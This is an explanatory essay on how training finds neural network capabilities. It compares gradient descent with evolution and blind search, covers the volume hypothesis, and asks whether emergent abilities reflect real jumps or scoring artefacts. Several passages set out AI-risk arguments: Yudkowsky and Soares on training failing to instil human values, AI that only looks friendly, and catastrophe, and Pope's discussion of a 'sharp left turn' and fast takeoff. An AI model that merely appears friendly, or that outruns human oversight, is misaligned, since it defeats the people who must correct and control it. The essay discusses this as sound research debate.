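# The predictability of capability gains in neural networks and the role of unexplained search in training

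## What designers choose and what training finds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data as numbers, repeatedly multiplies and adds them using its weights, and produces an answer. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of weights or more. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, adjusts the weights until the network does well on some measure. What the network can do depends on the final values of the weights. A capability is something a trained model can do, such as translating a sentence or repairing a faulty program, and researchers measure it by the model's success on a defined task.

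The people who build such a system still have plenty to decide. They specify:

- the architecture, meaning how the parts of the network connect and how many weights it has;
- the data it trains on;
- the objective, usually a formula that turns the network's output into a single number, the loss, which training then reduces;
- the optimiser, which is the rule for changing the weights in response to the loss;
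- the compute, or number of arithmetic operations they are willing to pay for, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Training finds a model's capabilities, in the sense that designers do not specify the values of the weights or the methods those values encode. A developer who wants a model to add long numbers does not have to write the rule for carrying a digit. The developer supplies text that contains sums, and training finds weights that produce the right digits, perhaps by carrying and perhaps by another method.

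### One weight, and then billions

A network with one weight and one training example is the smallest case that shows what "finding" involves. The network's output is its weight, w, times its input. In the training example, the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. The network outputs 2w, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16.

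The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weight. Here it equals 4(2w − 6), which is −16. The minus sign means that raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that depends on a step size the designers choose. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, and the loss drops from 16 to 0.64. A second step gives 2.92, a third 2.984, and the weight closes in on 3. (The step size matters. At 0.3 the first step would have overshot to 5.8, and the loss would have gone up to 31.36.)

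School algebra gives w = 3 without gradient descent, and the weight has a clear meaning, "multiply by three". With billions of weights, no formula gives the best setting in advance, and a single weight rarely means anything on its own. The gradient becomes a list of billions of slopes, one per weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass through the network, and every weight then moves slightly at the same time. Each step uses only a small batch of the data, so its direction is right on average but somewhat off in any particular case.

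If we add a second weight, so that the output is a × b × input, any pair of weights whose product is 3 fits the example perfectly. If both weights start at 1 and training takes small steps, both end near 1.73. If both start at −1, both end near −1.73. The two networks give the same answers with different weights. In real training, a random number generator supplies the starting weights and shuffles the data, and a number called the random seed determines the result of both. Two runs of the same design with different seeds will almost certainly end with different weights, but only experiments can show whether they also end with different capabilities.

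### What a language model trains on

Language models are trained in at least two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Greene (2026) describes the training loop in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model starts with random weights and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then computes a loss from how well the model predicted the real text, and uses backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the real text becomes more likely. The hope is that patterns learned this way will also help with text the model has never seen. This stage produces a base model.

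The loss here is the model's average surprise. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model's surprise at "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word after the first three. The loss is the average surprise over all the predicted tokens. If the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1, the three surprises are about 3.0, 0.7 and 2.3, and the loss is 2.0. Researchers also call the loss the log-perplexity. Its exponential is the perplexity, here about 7.4, which means the model was on average about as unsure as someone choosing evenly among seven or eight words.

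Greene shows that the same quantity, computed with base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. But the loss also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this makes figures from different developers hard to compare.

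The later stage that matters most for capabilities is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores its attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers specify the tasks and the scoring, and the model has to find answers that score well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Raschka instead describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. The two descriptions differ somewhat on whether later training teaches skills or makes existing ones accessible, which affects how much of a model's ability can be credited to reinforcement learning.

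The loss does not measure usefulness. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity concerns next-token prediction, not success at tasks. A task score is a model's result on a particular test, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Raschka still finds it "fascinating" how well log-perplexity tracks people's impression of a model's success at tasks. This relationship has been observed, but the formula for the loss does not guarantee it.

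### Who says that capabilities are found

Some of the people who build these systems hold this idea, and so do some of their sharpest critics. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published alongside the company's own loss figures, attributes the intelligence of modern AI to training a predictor on a very large body of text. He calls this "a much simpler and less interpretable process" than the collection of techniques, each targeting some capability, that makes AI look like older software from a distance. Those techniques exist, he says, but they are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the training. His earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes AI as, to a first approximation, the product of one straightforward optimisation step repeated an enormous number of times, and calls it "grown more than designed". Dario Amodei, the chief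 executive of Anthropic, credits nearly the same phrase to his co-founder Chris Olah. He compares the work to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, in that developers set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably be a catastrophe, start from the same premise. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they answer the objection that nobody can build what nobody understands. They argue that past progress needed little understanding of intelligence because gradient descent does not require it, and neither did natural selection. A companion piece, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, distinguishes expertise in training models from expertise in the models themselves. Engineers write ordinary, readable code that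 adjusts a model's numbers, and they can know a great deal about making that code produce more capable models, including many tricks, while knowing very little about the models that result.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the optimiser as tweaking numbers "by trial and error", which is loose. In the one-weight example, the gradient showed which way to move the weight before it moved, whereas a blind search would have had to try both directions and keep the better one. Developers also have some say in what training finds. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics in particular by concentrating on it, but says that the company has other priorities. Developers decide where to search and how hard, but they do not write the method that the search finds.

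### Four claims that often arrive together

Once someone accepts that training finds capabilities, several further statements tend to come along as if they were part of the same thought:

- The designers do not understand the result.
- Chance shapes the result.
- Nobody can predict gains in capability.
- Progress is therefore slow and costly. (In another version, it is therefore fast and cheap.)

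Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, but people arguing about AI often prove one and then assert another.

Ignorance of the result is the best supported of the four, at least as a broad statement. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models, and later told the UK Parliament the same. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another of the Yudkowsky and Soares pieces, recounts that researchers at leading laboratories who study the insides of models flatly rejected this. People may still be able to predict what training will produce without understanding how the resulting model works. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, gave Quanta Magazine (2025) the example of a tomato: "Put a tomato seed into the ground and you get a tomato plant". The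 gardener waters it and weeds around it, but has no idea how it works. Wattenberg was describing a lack of understanding, but a gardener who has kept records for a few summers can predict in April roughly when the fruit will come and how much there will be. People could do this long before they had heard of genes or photosynthesis.

The loss plays a similar role in AI. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They can do this without knowing how any of the model's abilities work.

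Forecasts of capability gains are weaker than a gardener's because the gardener can rely on many earlier tomatoes, while the developer of the largest model yet is working at a size nobody has tried. A forecast based only on past regularity gives no warning of when that regularity will fail, but knowledge of the mechanism might. So understanding the mechanism would help prediction, even though some prediction is possible without it.

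Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. When Amodei calls the outcome of training unpredictable, he means the model's exact internal structure. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a different complaint about OpenAI's published losses, which is that "Not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is compatible with Kaplan's statement. A developer may forecast a model's general strength well and still not know whether the model will be able to do a specific task, such as finding flaws in software. The claim that capability gains are unpredictable is therefore too vague to be true or false until someone specifies whether the gain is in the loss, in an average over many tests, or in one particular skill.

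Whether a training run involves chance is a separate question from whether people can predict its result. In the two-weight network, the starting point determines whether both weights end up positive or both negative, but their product is predictable either way, so chance affects the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Conversely, a run with a fixed seed and no other source of randomness will produce the same result each time, but people may still be unable to predict that result without running it.

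Yudkowsky and Soares use the lack of understanding to argue that ignorance will not hold progress back. Someone else could start from the same premise and conclude that people who lack understanding must try many things, and that each try at the largest scale is ruinously expensive. Which conclusion is right depends on how many trials are needed, what each one costs, and whether cheap trials on small models are a good guide to large ones. Progress can also be costly without being slow. Pachocki observes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute, which suggests that discovery is expensive, and in the same essay he worries that progress is so rapid that developers should slow down.

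### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical theory can prove what a learning procedure will or will not do under stated assumptions, but real networks seldom meet those assumptions. Pachocki says that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will behave on cases unlike those it trained on, and he doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Researchers can also run experiments on small, artificial tasks, which they can repeat with little compute while examining every weight. These experiments can establish that a certain mechanism exists, but not that a large language model relies on it.

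Researchers can measure the effect of chance only by repeating a training run with nothing changed but the random seed. Comparing released models doesn't isolate this effect, because each model typically comes from one long run and differs from its predecessor in data, size and later training. For reinforcement learning, the useful comparison is between the same model before and after training. If the base model already succeeds once in a thousand attempts, training has made a rare behaviour common. If it never succeeds, the behaviour may be new, or the researchers may have stopped sampling too early.

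Inspecting a trained network gives the most direct evidence of whether anyone understands it, and can show how it produces an answer. A researcher who studies the course of training told Quanta Magazine (2025) that most such work examines how a model works, usually by looking inside it at the end of training, while she studies why it works that way. Answering one question does not answer the other, and even a complete explanation of a finished model would not predict the next one.

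Claims about prediction need forecasts recorded before the result was known. Extrapolating from small models to a large one is the cleanest test, since the same team controls both. Such an extrapolation may predict the loss correctly but not a task score. Public forecasts about released models are a messier test, because a forecaster who misses may have misjudged the technology or may not have known how much a company was about to spend. Accounts of compute and money can establish how much of each developers used to build their models. It is harder to say whether better understanding would have let them build the same models with less, since nobody has built them that way.

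## Is gradient descent like evolution?

People who call AI systems grown rather than designed often compare training with natural selection. In both cases, a process that nobody steers in detail produces something that works. But the two processes use very different information, and whether that matters depends on what one wants to infer from the comparison.

### Blind and informed steps

Blind variation and selection is a loop in which changes arise without any information about which would help, and those that score better become more common. In biology, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply the changes, and differences in survival and reproduction select among them. "Blind" refers only to the direction of each change, and a blind search can still produce large improvements with enough tries.

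The one-weight network again starts at w = 1, with a loss of 16, and the right answer is w = 3. A blind search might randomly draw a change of −0.4, try w = 0.6, find that the loss has risen to 23.04, and discard the change. If it next draws 0.3, the loss at w = 1.3 is 11.56, so it keeps the change. Each try yields one number, the new loss, which the search uses only to decide whether to keep the change. With a single weight, knowing the slope in advance is only a small advantage, since about half of all small random changes reduce the loss anyway.

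| Process | What each step uses | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How many offspring each organism leaves | Mutation, the mixing of genes, luck in survival | Genes whose carriers leave more offspring |
| Mutate and accept | The loss before and after one random change | The change | Changes that lower the loss |
| Guess and check | Whether a random set of weights fits the training data | All the weights | The first set that fits |
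| Gradient descent | The slope of the loss for every weight | Starting weights, order of the data | The current weights, after each has moved down its slope |

It is debatable whether gradient descent selects anything. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), an online post, calls gradient descent a central example of search because it typically evaluates the objective on millions of candidates before returning an answer. A commenter on the post objects that almost none of gradient descent's work comes from evaluating candidates directly. Both are partly right, because training measures the loss at millions of settings of the weights but doesn't generate rival settings and choose between them. Developers do that when they try several designs on small models and keep the best one.

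### What the slope is worth

The advantage of knowing the slope grows with the number of weights. A network's n weights can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The gradient gives one direction in this space, and a mutation gives another at random. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well they line up. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

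If the axes are turned so that the first one lies along the gradient, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random arrow of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squares of the arrow's n coordinates add up to 1. All directions are equally likely, so each squared coordinate has the same average, and the squared cosine therefore averages 1/n.

A simple example shows how much slower blind search can be than gradient descent. Suppose the loss surface is a round bowl, with the loss equal to half the squared distance from the bottom. One gradient step of the right length goes straight to the bottom. A blind search instead moves along a random line and stops at the lowest point on that line. Each step removes a fraction of the loss equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the line and the gradient. (This favors blind search, which would normally have to find the best step length.) With two weights,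 the average step removes half the loss. With a hundred weights it removes 1%, and with a billion it removes a billionth. After a billion such steps, about 37% of the loss would remain.

In a model with a billion parameters, backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, using a few times the computation needed to measure the loss once. This is the biggest mathematical difference between gradient descent and blind search.

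The figure of a billion is a worst case because it applies to a loss surface shaped like a round bowl, which real ones are not. If only a thousand directions affected the loss, the relevant n would be a thousand, since moving along the other directions would not change the loss. How far real models fall below a billion has to be measured.

### Mutations that add up to a gradient

A search that discards its failures wastes information, because a change that makes things much worse suggests that the opposite change would help. Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, use failures as well as successes. They add small random perturbations to all the weights, score every perturbed network, and combine the results:

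gradient of the score ≈ average of [ score(θ + σε) × ε ] ÷ σ

Here θ is the list of weights, ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is the noise size.

The one-weight network gives a quick check, with the loss in place of the score. Let σ be 0.1 and use the two perturbations +1 and −1. At w = 1.1 the loss is 14.44, and at w = 0.9 it is 17.64. Multiplying each loss by its perturbation and averaging gives (14.44 − 17.64)/2 = −1.6. Dividing by 0.1 gives −16, which is the slope that calculus gave. (The match is exact because this loss is a parabola. On other surfaces it is only approximate.)

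The formula works because, for small noise, the new score is roughly the old score plus σ times the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's slope times its perturbation. Multiplying this by one weight's perturbation and averaging over many tries removes the old score, because perturbations average zero. It also removes the slopes of all the other weights, because their perturbations are independent of this one. The result is σ times the chosen weight's slope, and dividing by σ gives the slope.

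Averaged mutations approximate a gradient, but a good approximation takes many of them. Subtracting the old score from each new score reduces the noise. With that subtraction, m perturbations give an estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient is roughly m/(m + n), where n is the number of parameters. This is about 1/n for a single perturbation and reaches one half at about n perturbations.

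Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that even a simple mutate-and-accept loop follows the gradient on average. At each step, their procedure adds a random number of typical size σ to every weight of a single network, with no population. It keeps the change if the loss falls, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔ) if the loss rises by Δ, so a larger β makes the rule stricter. When σ is very small, each step moves the weights by −βσ²/2 times the gradient, plus random noise. If the procedure rejects every increase in loss, the average movement is still straight downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope.

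The result is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. A single run behaves like gradient descent with added noise, which disappears only after averaging many independent runs from the same starting weights. Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine wave, and the average of 1,000 runs closely tracked gradient descent. They also tested it on a deeper network with 7,489 weights. With larger mutations the match broke down, although the networks could still learn until the mutations got too big.

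The theorem doesn't contradict the 1/n argument, because the two methods can follow the same path while using very different amounts of computation. A mutation of all n weights has a length of about σ√n, but under the strictest rule the average progress is only σ/√(2π). That is about 1/217 of the mutation's length for the network with 7,489 weights, and about 1/79,000 for a billion weights.

Where the theorem's conditions hold, a blind method and gradient descent produce the same networks on average, so a blind method need not end up with a different kind of network. But the theorem doesn't make natural selection equivalent to gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues say that richer schemes, in which populations exchange information or the network's structure mutates, do not reduce to simple gradient descent, and living things do both.

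### Does it matter how the weights were found?

A large network usually has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so an enormous number of weight settings fit perfectly. Some of these do well on new cases and others badly. The usual explanation for why training finds good ones is that gradient descent is biased towards them. The volume hypothesis is that good settings take up far more of the space of settings that fit, so almost any method of finding a fit, even random guessing, would probably land on one.

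Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with random sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using small tasks with two possible answers. In one task, they used gradient descent to train a million networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 new images. There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images, but a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results. Random sampling favoured the same labellings, mostly with probabilities within a factor of ten of those for gradient descent. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling.

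They used a Gaussian process to approximate the results of random sampling, because drawing random weights until a network fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long. This approximation becomes exact only for infinitely wide networks. So the result is strong evidence that the architecture already favours certain answers, but weaker evidence about what random sampling would do with a network of ordinary width.

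Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew weights at random until a network classified every training image correctly. Networks found this way were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. This guess-and-check method limited them to very little data. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the networks had over 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images. The accuracies are comparable only between networks with similar training losses, according to the same slides, and gradient descent does much better without that restriction.

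Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that gradient descent matched guess and check partly because Chiang's group had started gradient descent from unusually large weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so once every training image is classified correctly, the loss is almost zero, the slopes vanish and training stalls. With 16 training images and those starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed the same.

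Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent on networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but gradient descent improved nearly all of them. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the volume hypothesis, at least when data are scarce. Making networks wider helped gradient descent but not guess and check, and making them deeper tended to hurt both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, a much simpler model, so the effect of depth seems to depend on the setting.

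The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used a technique from statistical physics to estimate the accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data, without having to find one by chance. In the basic architecture tested, with 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical fitting network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap shrank from 30 percentage points to under 14.

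Across all the networks and datasets tested, the gap shrank as the number of images rose from 30 to 300, but it grew again between 300 and 600 in a third of the comparisons. It would therefore be rash to assume that the gap would reach zero with more data. Every weight in these networks was either +1 or −1, and 600 images is a tiny dataset by modern standards. However, Pakman and colleagues cite work by Yang and others, with more data, in which typical networks that fit the training data often did as well as gradient descent or better.

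Even if the volume hypothesis were entirely right, it would describe where a search ends up, not how long it takes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, from that model's starting distribution. They put it at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The chance of drawing any equally good network must be higher, but it is still safe to say that random sampling is not a practical way to build a language model.

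But random guessing can work once a model has been pretrained. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the larger the share of random changes that improved its score on a given task. Most of the improved versions were better at one task and worse at others. The paper also tested keeping the 50 best versions from a large batch and having them vote on each answer. On models of up to 8 billion weights, with equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat both standard reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, which also work on language models.

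These results make guessing look slightly better than it is. The vote requires 50 answers to each question, while the reinforcement-learning models in the main comparison gave one, and Gan and Isola find that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Still, the experiment suggests that changes in a great many directions improve a large pretrained model, so improving one is much easier than the 1/n argument implies. In a toy version, random changes to a network with no pretraining produced no improvement, but the same approach worked after pretraining on a varied set of curves.

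### What the comparison supports

Yudkowsky and Soares have popularized the evolution analogy, and they are more careful about its limits than their phrase "trial and error" suggests. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from their online supplement, they write that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". This is right if "blindly" means without understanding, but wrong by a factor of up to n if it means without information about direction.

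For the claim that developers do not understand the result, only the first meaning matters. *Why does gradient descent matter?* argues that engineers who ask for a new capability get a mostly working answer that none of them chose, which limits how far they can shape the system's behaviour. This argument doesn't really need the comparison with evolution, though. Gradient descent found w = 3 in the one-weight network, and anyone can understand that result. A billion weights from a lucky guess would be as hard to understand as a billion from gradient descent. The opacity comes from having so many interacting numbers that nobody wrote, whether or not the search was blind.

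In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) rejects the analogy as a forecast of how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could, among other things, come to understand subjects new to it. The analogy, as he defines it, has three parts: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is by itself the AGI. He expects AGI to lack at least one of these.

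His own comparison matches the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. The only counterpart to evolution is the engineers themselves. He argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are very complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but are built on a few simple principles, so he expects people to keep designing them by hand.

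Byrnes conceded that one could call GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a learning algorithm that an automated search found, but he doubted that this sort of learning would be enough for AGI. Later language models have also mostly answered with fixed weights, yet they have become far more capable, so his doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Trained models are still opaque in his picture, because engineers understand the learning algorithm but the search fills in what the model learns.

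The differences between gradient descent and evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares concede start to matter in the case for unpredictability. Natural selection works through a genome of 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and adds only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Their example, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each would take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. They infer that natural selection is under much more pressure to find compact tricks, such as making people actually friendly because that is a simple way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate patterns.

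*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* makes a similar point about the genome, though one commenter thinks the bottleneck mattered less than this suggests. Natural selection is less constrained in one respect, because it can change how an organism is put together, whereas gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a structure that engineers have fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should expect training to reproduce human values. They add that even evolution would almost certainly give different results if it were rerun from around the jellyfish stage. This is a good reason not to predict an AI's character from human history, but it isn't evidence that two training runs of the same design will differ. Organisms evolve among other organisms that are also changing, while the text in a pretraining dataset stays the same whatever the model does. In experiments by Mingard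 and colleagues, a million runs repeatedly produced the same few tens of labellings, although only for new images much like the training images.

### Why human abilities took off

Some people also use evolution to argue that AI capabilities will jump. Human brains changed slowly over millions of years, and then human abilities grew rapidly in a tiny fraction of that time. If training is like evolution, it might likewise produce a system that suddenly starts improving much faster than training can improve it. People who worry about AI risk call this a "sharp left turn".

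Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Each animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in the genes carries over to the next generation. Culture changed this by letting people pass on some of what they had learned.

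He estimates the size of the change by counting updates. If a brain makes two updates per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. These figures are crude because it isn't clear how to compare a moment's learning in one brain with a generation of natural selection, but culture would still be much faster even if the estimate were far too high.

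AI developers put most of their compute into one large run and keep the weights, rather than running millions of small learners, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. So there is no comparable store of wasted learning for an AI to unlock. Each new model does start from scratch, but Pope argues that reusing its predecessor's training would add little, because each leading model uses far more compute than the last. If each model used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the latest. This argument weakens if successive models use similar amounts.

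If Pope is right about the mechanism, the human jump is evidence neither that AI will jump nor that its progress will be smooth. He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems came to contribute more to AI research than people do, or if they gathered their own training data much faster than human scientists could. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture. His argument doesn't cover what happens within a single training run, where a skill might appear suddenly for reasons unrelated to genes or culture.

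## Why a capability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly

As developers add weights, data or compute, a language model's loss usually falls smoothly. Its score on a particular task, however, can stay near zero across a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers call such a sudden gain emergence.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. All-or-nothing scoring may make a gradual improvement look sudden, the loss may look smooth because it averages over many small jumps, or training may make progress that neither the score nor the loss shows. Different explanations may apply to different tasks, and sometimes more than one may apply to the same task.

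### The jumps of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of sudden gains and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the smaller models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and the model with 13 billion weights, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did clearly better. Adding four- and five-digit numbers took 175 billion weights and more than ten times the compute. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights to do the short problems, so the threshold depended on the family of models as well as on the task.

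One of the tasks, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM, with much the same design but 540 billion weights, later beat chance, so GPT-3 had apparently failed because of its scale rather than its design.

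Current models do these tasks easily. Even at the time, "sudden" overstated what the results showed. Each model family had only a handful of sizes, and the charts used a logarithmic scale, which makes a tenfold increase in compute look like a short step. PaLM's gain on Word in Context came somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion weights, and a skill that improved steadily across that gap would have looked the same.

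Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks. The loss was already falling at model sizes where the task scores were still flat.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

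| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Loss per token | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 82% |

Between the first two rows, the model goes from four mistakes per answer to one, and its exact-match rate goes from almost nothing to more than a third. For an answer of L tokens, the general formula is:

exact-match rate = p^L = e^(−L × loss per token)

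So a loss that falls smoothly can produce a score that stays near zero and then climbs fast, and longer answers make the effect stronger. (Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this argument on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved steadily with size. The paper also added test questions, because a short test can miss a small ability. A model that gets 1% of answers right will probably score zero on a test of 50 questions. With enough questions, every model did better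 than chance.

BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, supplied many of the claimed examples of sudden gains. In a hand-made list of these examples, over 92% appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks without jumps used the same rules. Schaeffer and colleagues showed the effect of scoring more directly by creating jumps deliberately. Image networks that improved steadily with size showed a sudden gain when a point required several correct images in a row.

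*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that when an underlying score rises towards 1 in arbitrarily small steps, a pass-or-fail version of it still jumps from 0 to 1 at a single step. A jump in a pass-or-fail score therefore doesn't show that the ability itself jumped, although it may have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that mixing easy and hard questions in one test can also create an apparent threshold.

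Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some earlier claims appear to be mirages, and it states that it is not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

The scoring argument assumes that per-token accuracy improves smoothly, but doesn't explain why a model improves at the task or how large the model must be to reach 95%. Exact match is also sometimes the right score. A computer program with one wrong token in twenty will often fail to run, so for its user the ability does appear late and suddenly.

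Multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way, because the answer is a single choice, not a long chain of tokens whose probabilities multiply. Partly for this reason, Wei and colleagues in 2022 called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer and colleagues replied by rescoring multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. With four options, an even guess scores 0.75 and certainty in the right answer scores 0. The jumps they examined in the LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score.

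But finer scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the same kind of score on two large sets of exam questions, one English and one Chinese, and performance still started to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This happened whether the measure was accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the right option.

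Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, says that the debate over metrics misses the point, because an emergent ability is a property of the whole network that nobody can derive from its individual neurons. An ability could be emergent in this sense and still appear gradually, at a model size that people had forecast.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

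In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) take the jumps as real and ask how they could add up to a smooth loss. They suppose that a network learns indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and that it has either learned a given piece or not. Some pieces are needed constantly for predicting text and others very rarely, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

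They assume that the k-th most used skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is some positive number. They also assume that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it. After the network has learned n skills, the avoidable loss that remains comes from all the skills it still lacks:

remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α ÷ α

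The last step replaces the sum with the area under a curve. If α is 1, the skills have relative frequencies of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. After 10 skills the remaining loss is about 1/10, and after 100 skills it is about 1/100. Learning the 101st skill lowers the remaining loss by only about 1%, which is too small to notice on a chart. But a test of that one skill would go from failure to success.

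Suppose every skill takes up the same number of weights. The number of skills a network can learn is then proportional to its size, so the loss follows the same power law in size. If a skill instead requires a fixed number of relevant training examples, the network needs a larger dataset to learn rarer skills. With α = 1, learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure, made up of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each input was a code for one of the puzzles followed by 100 bits, and the answer depended on whether three particular bits had an odd or even sum. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the formula predicts, and the networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency.

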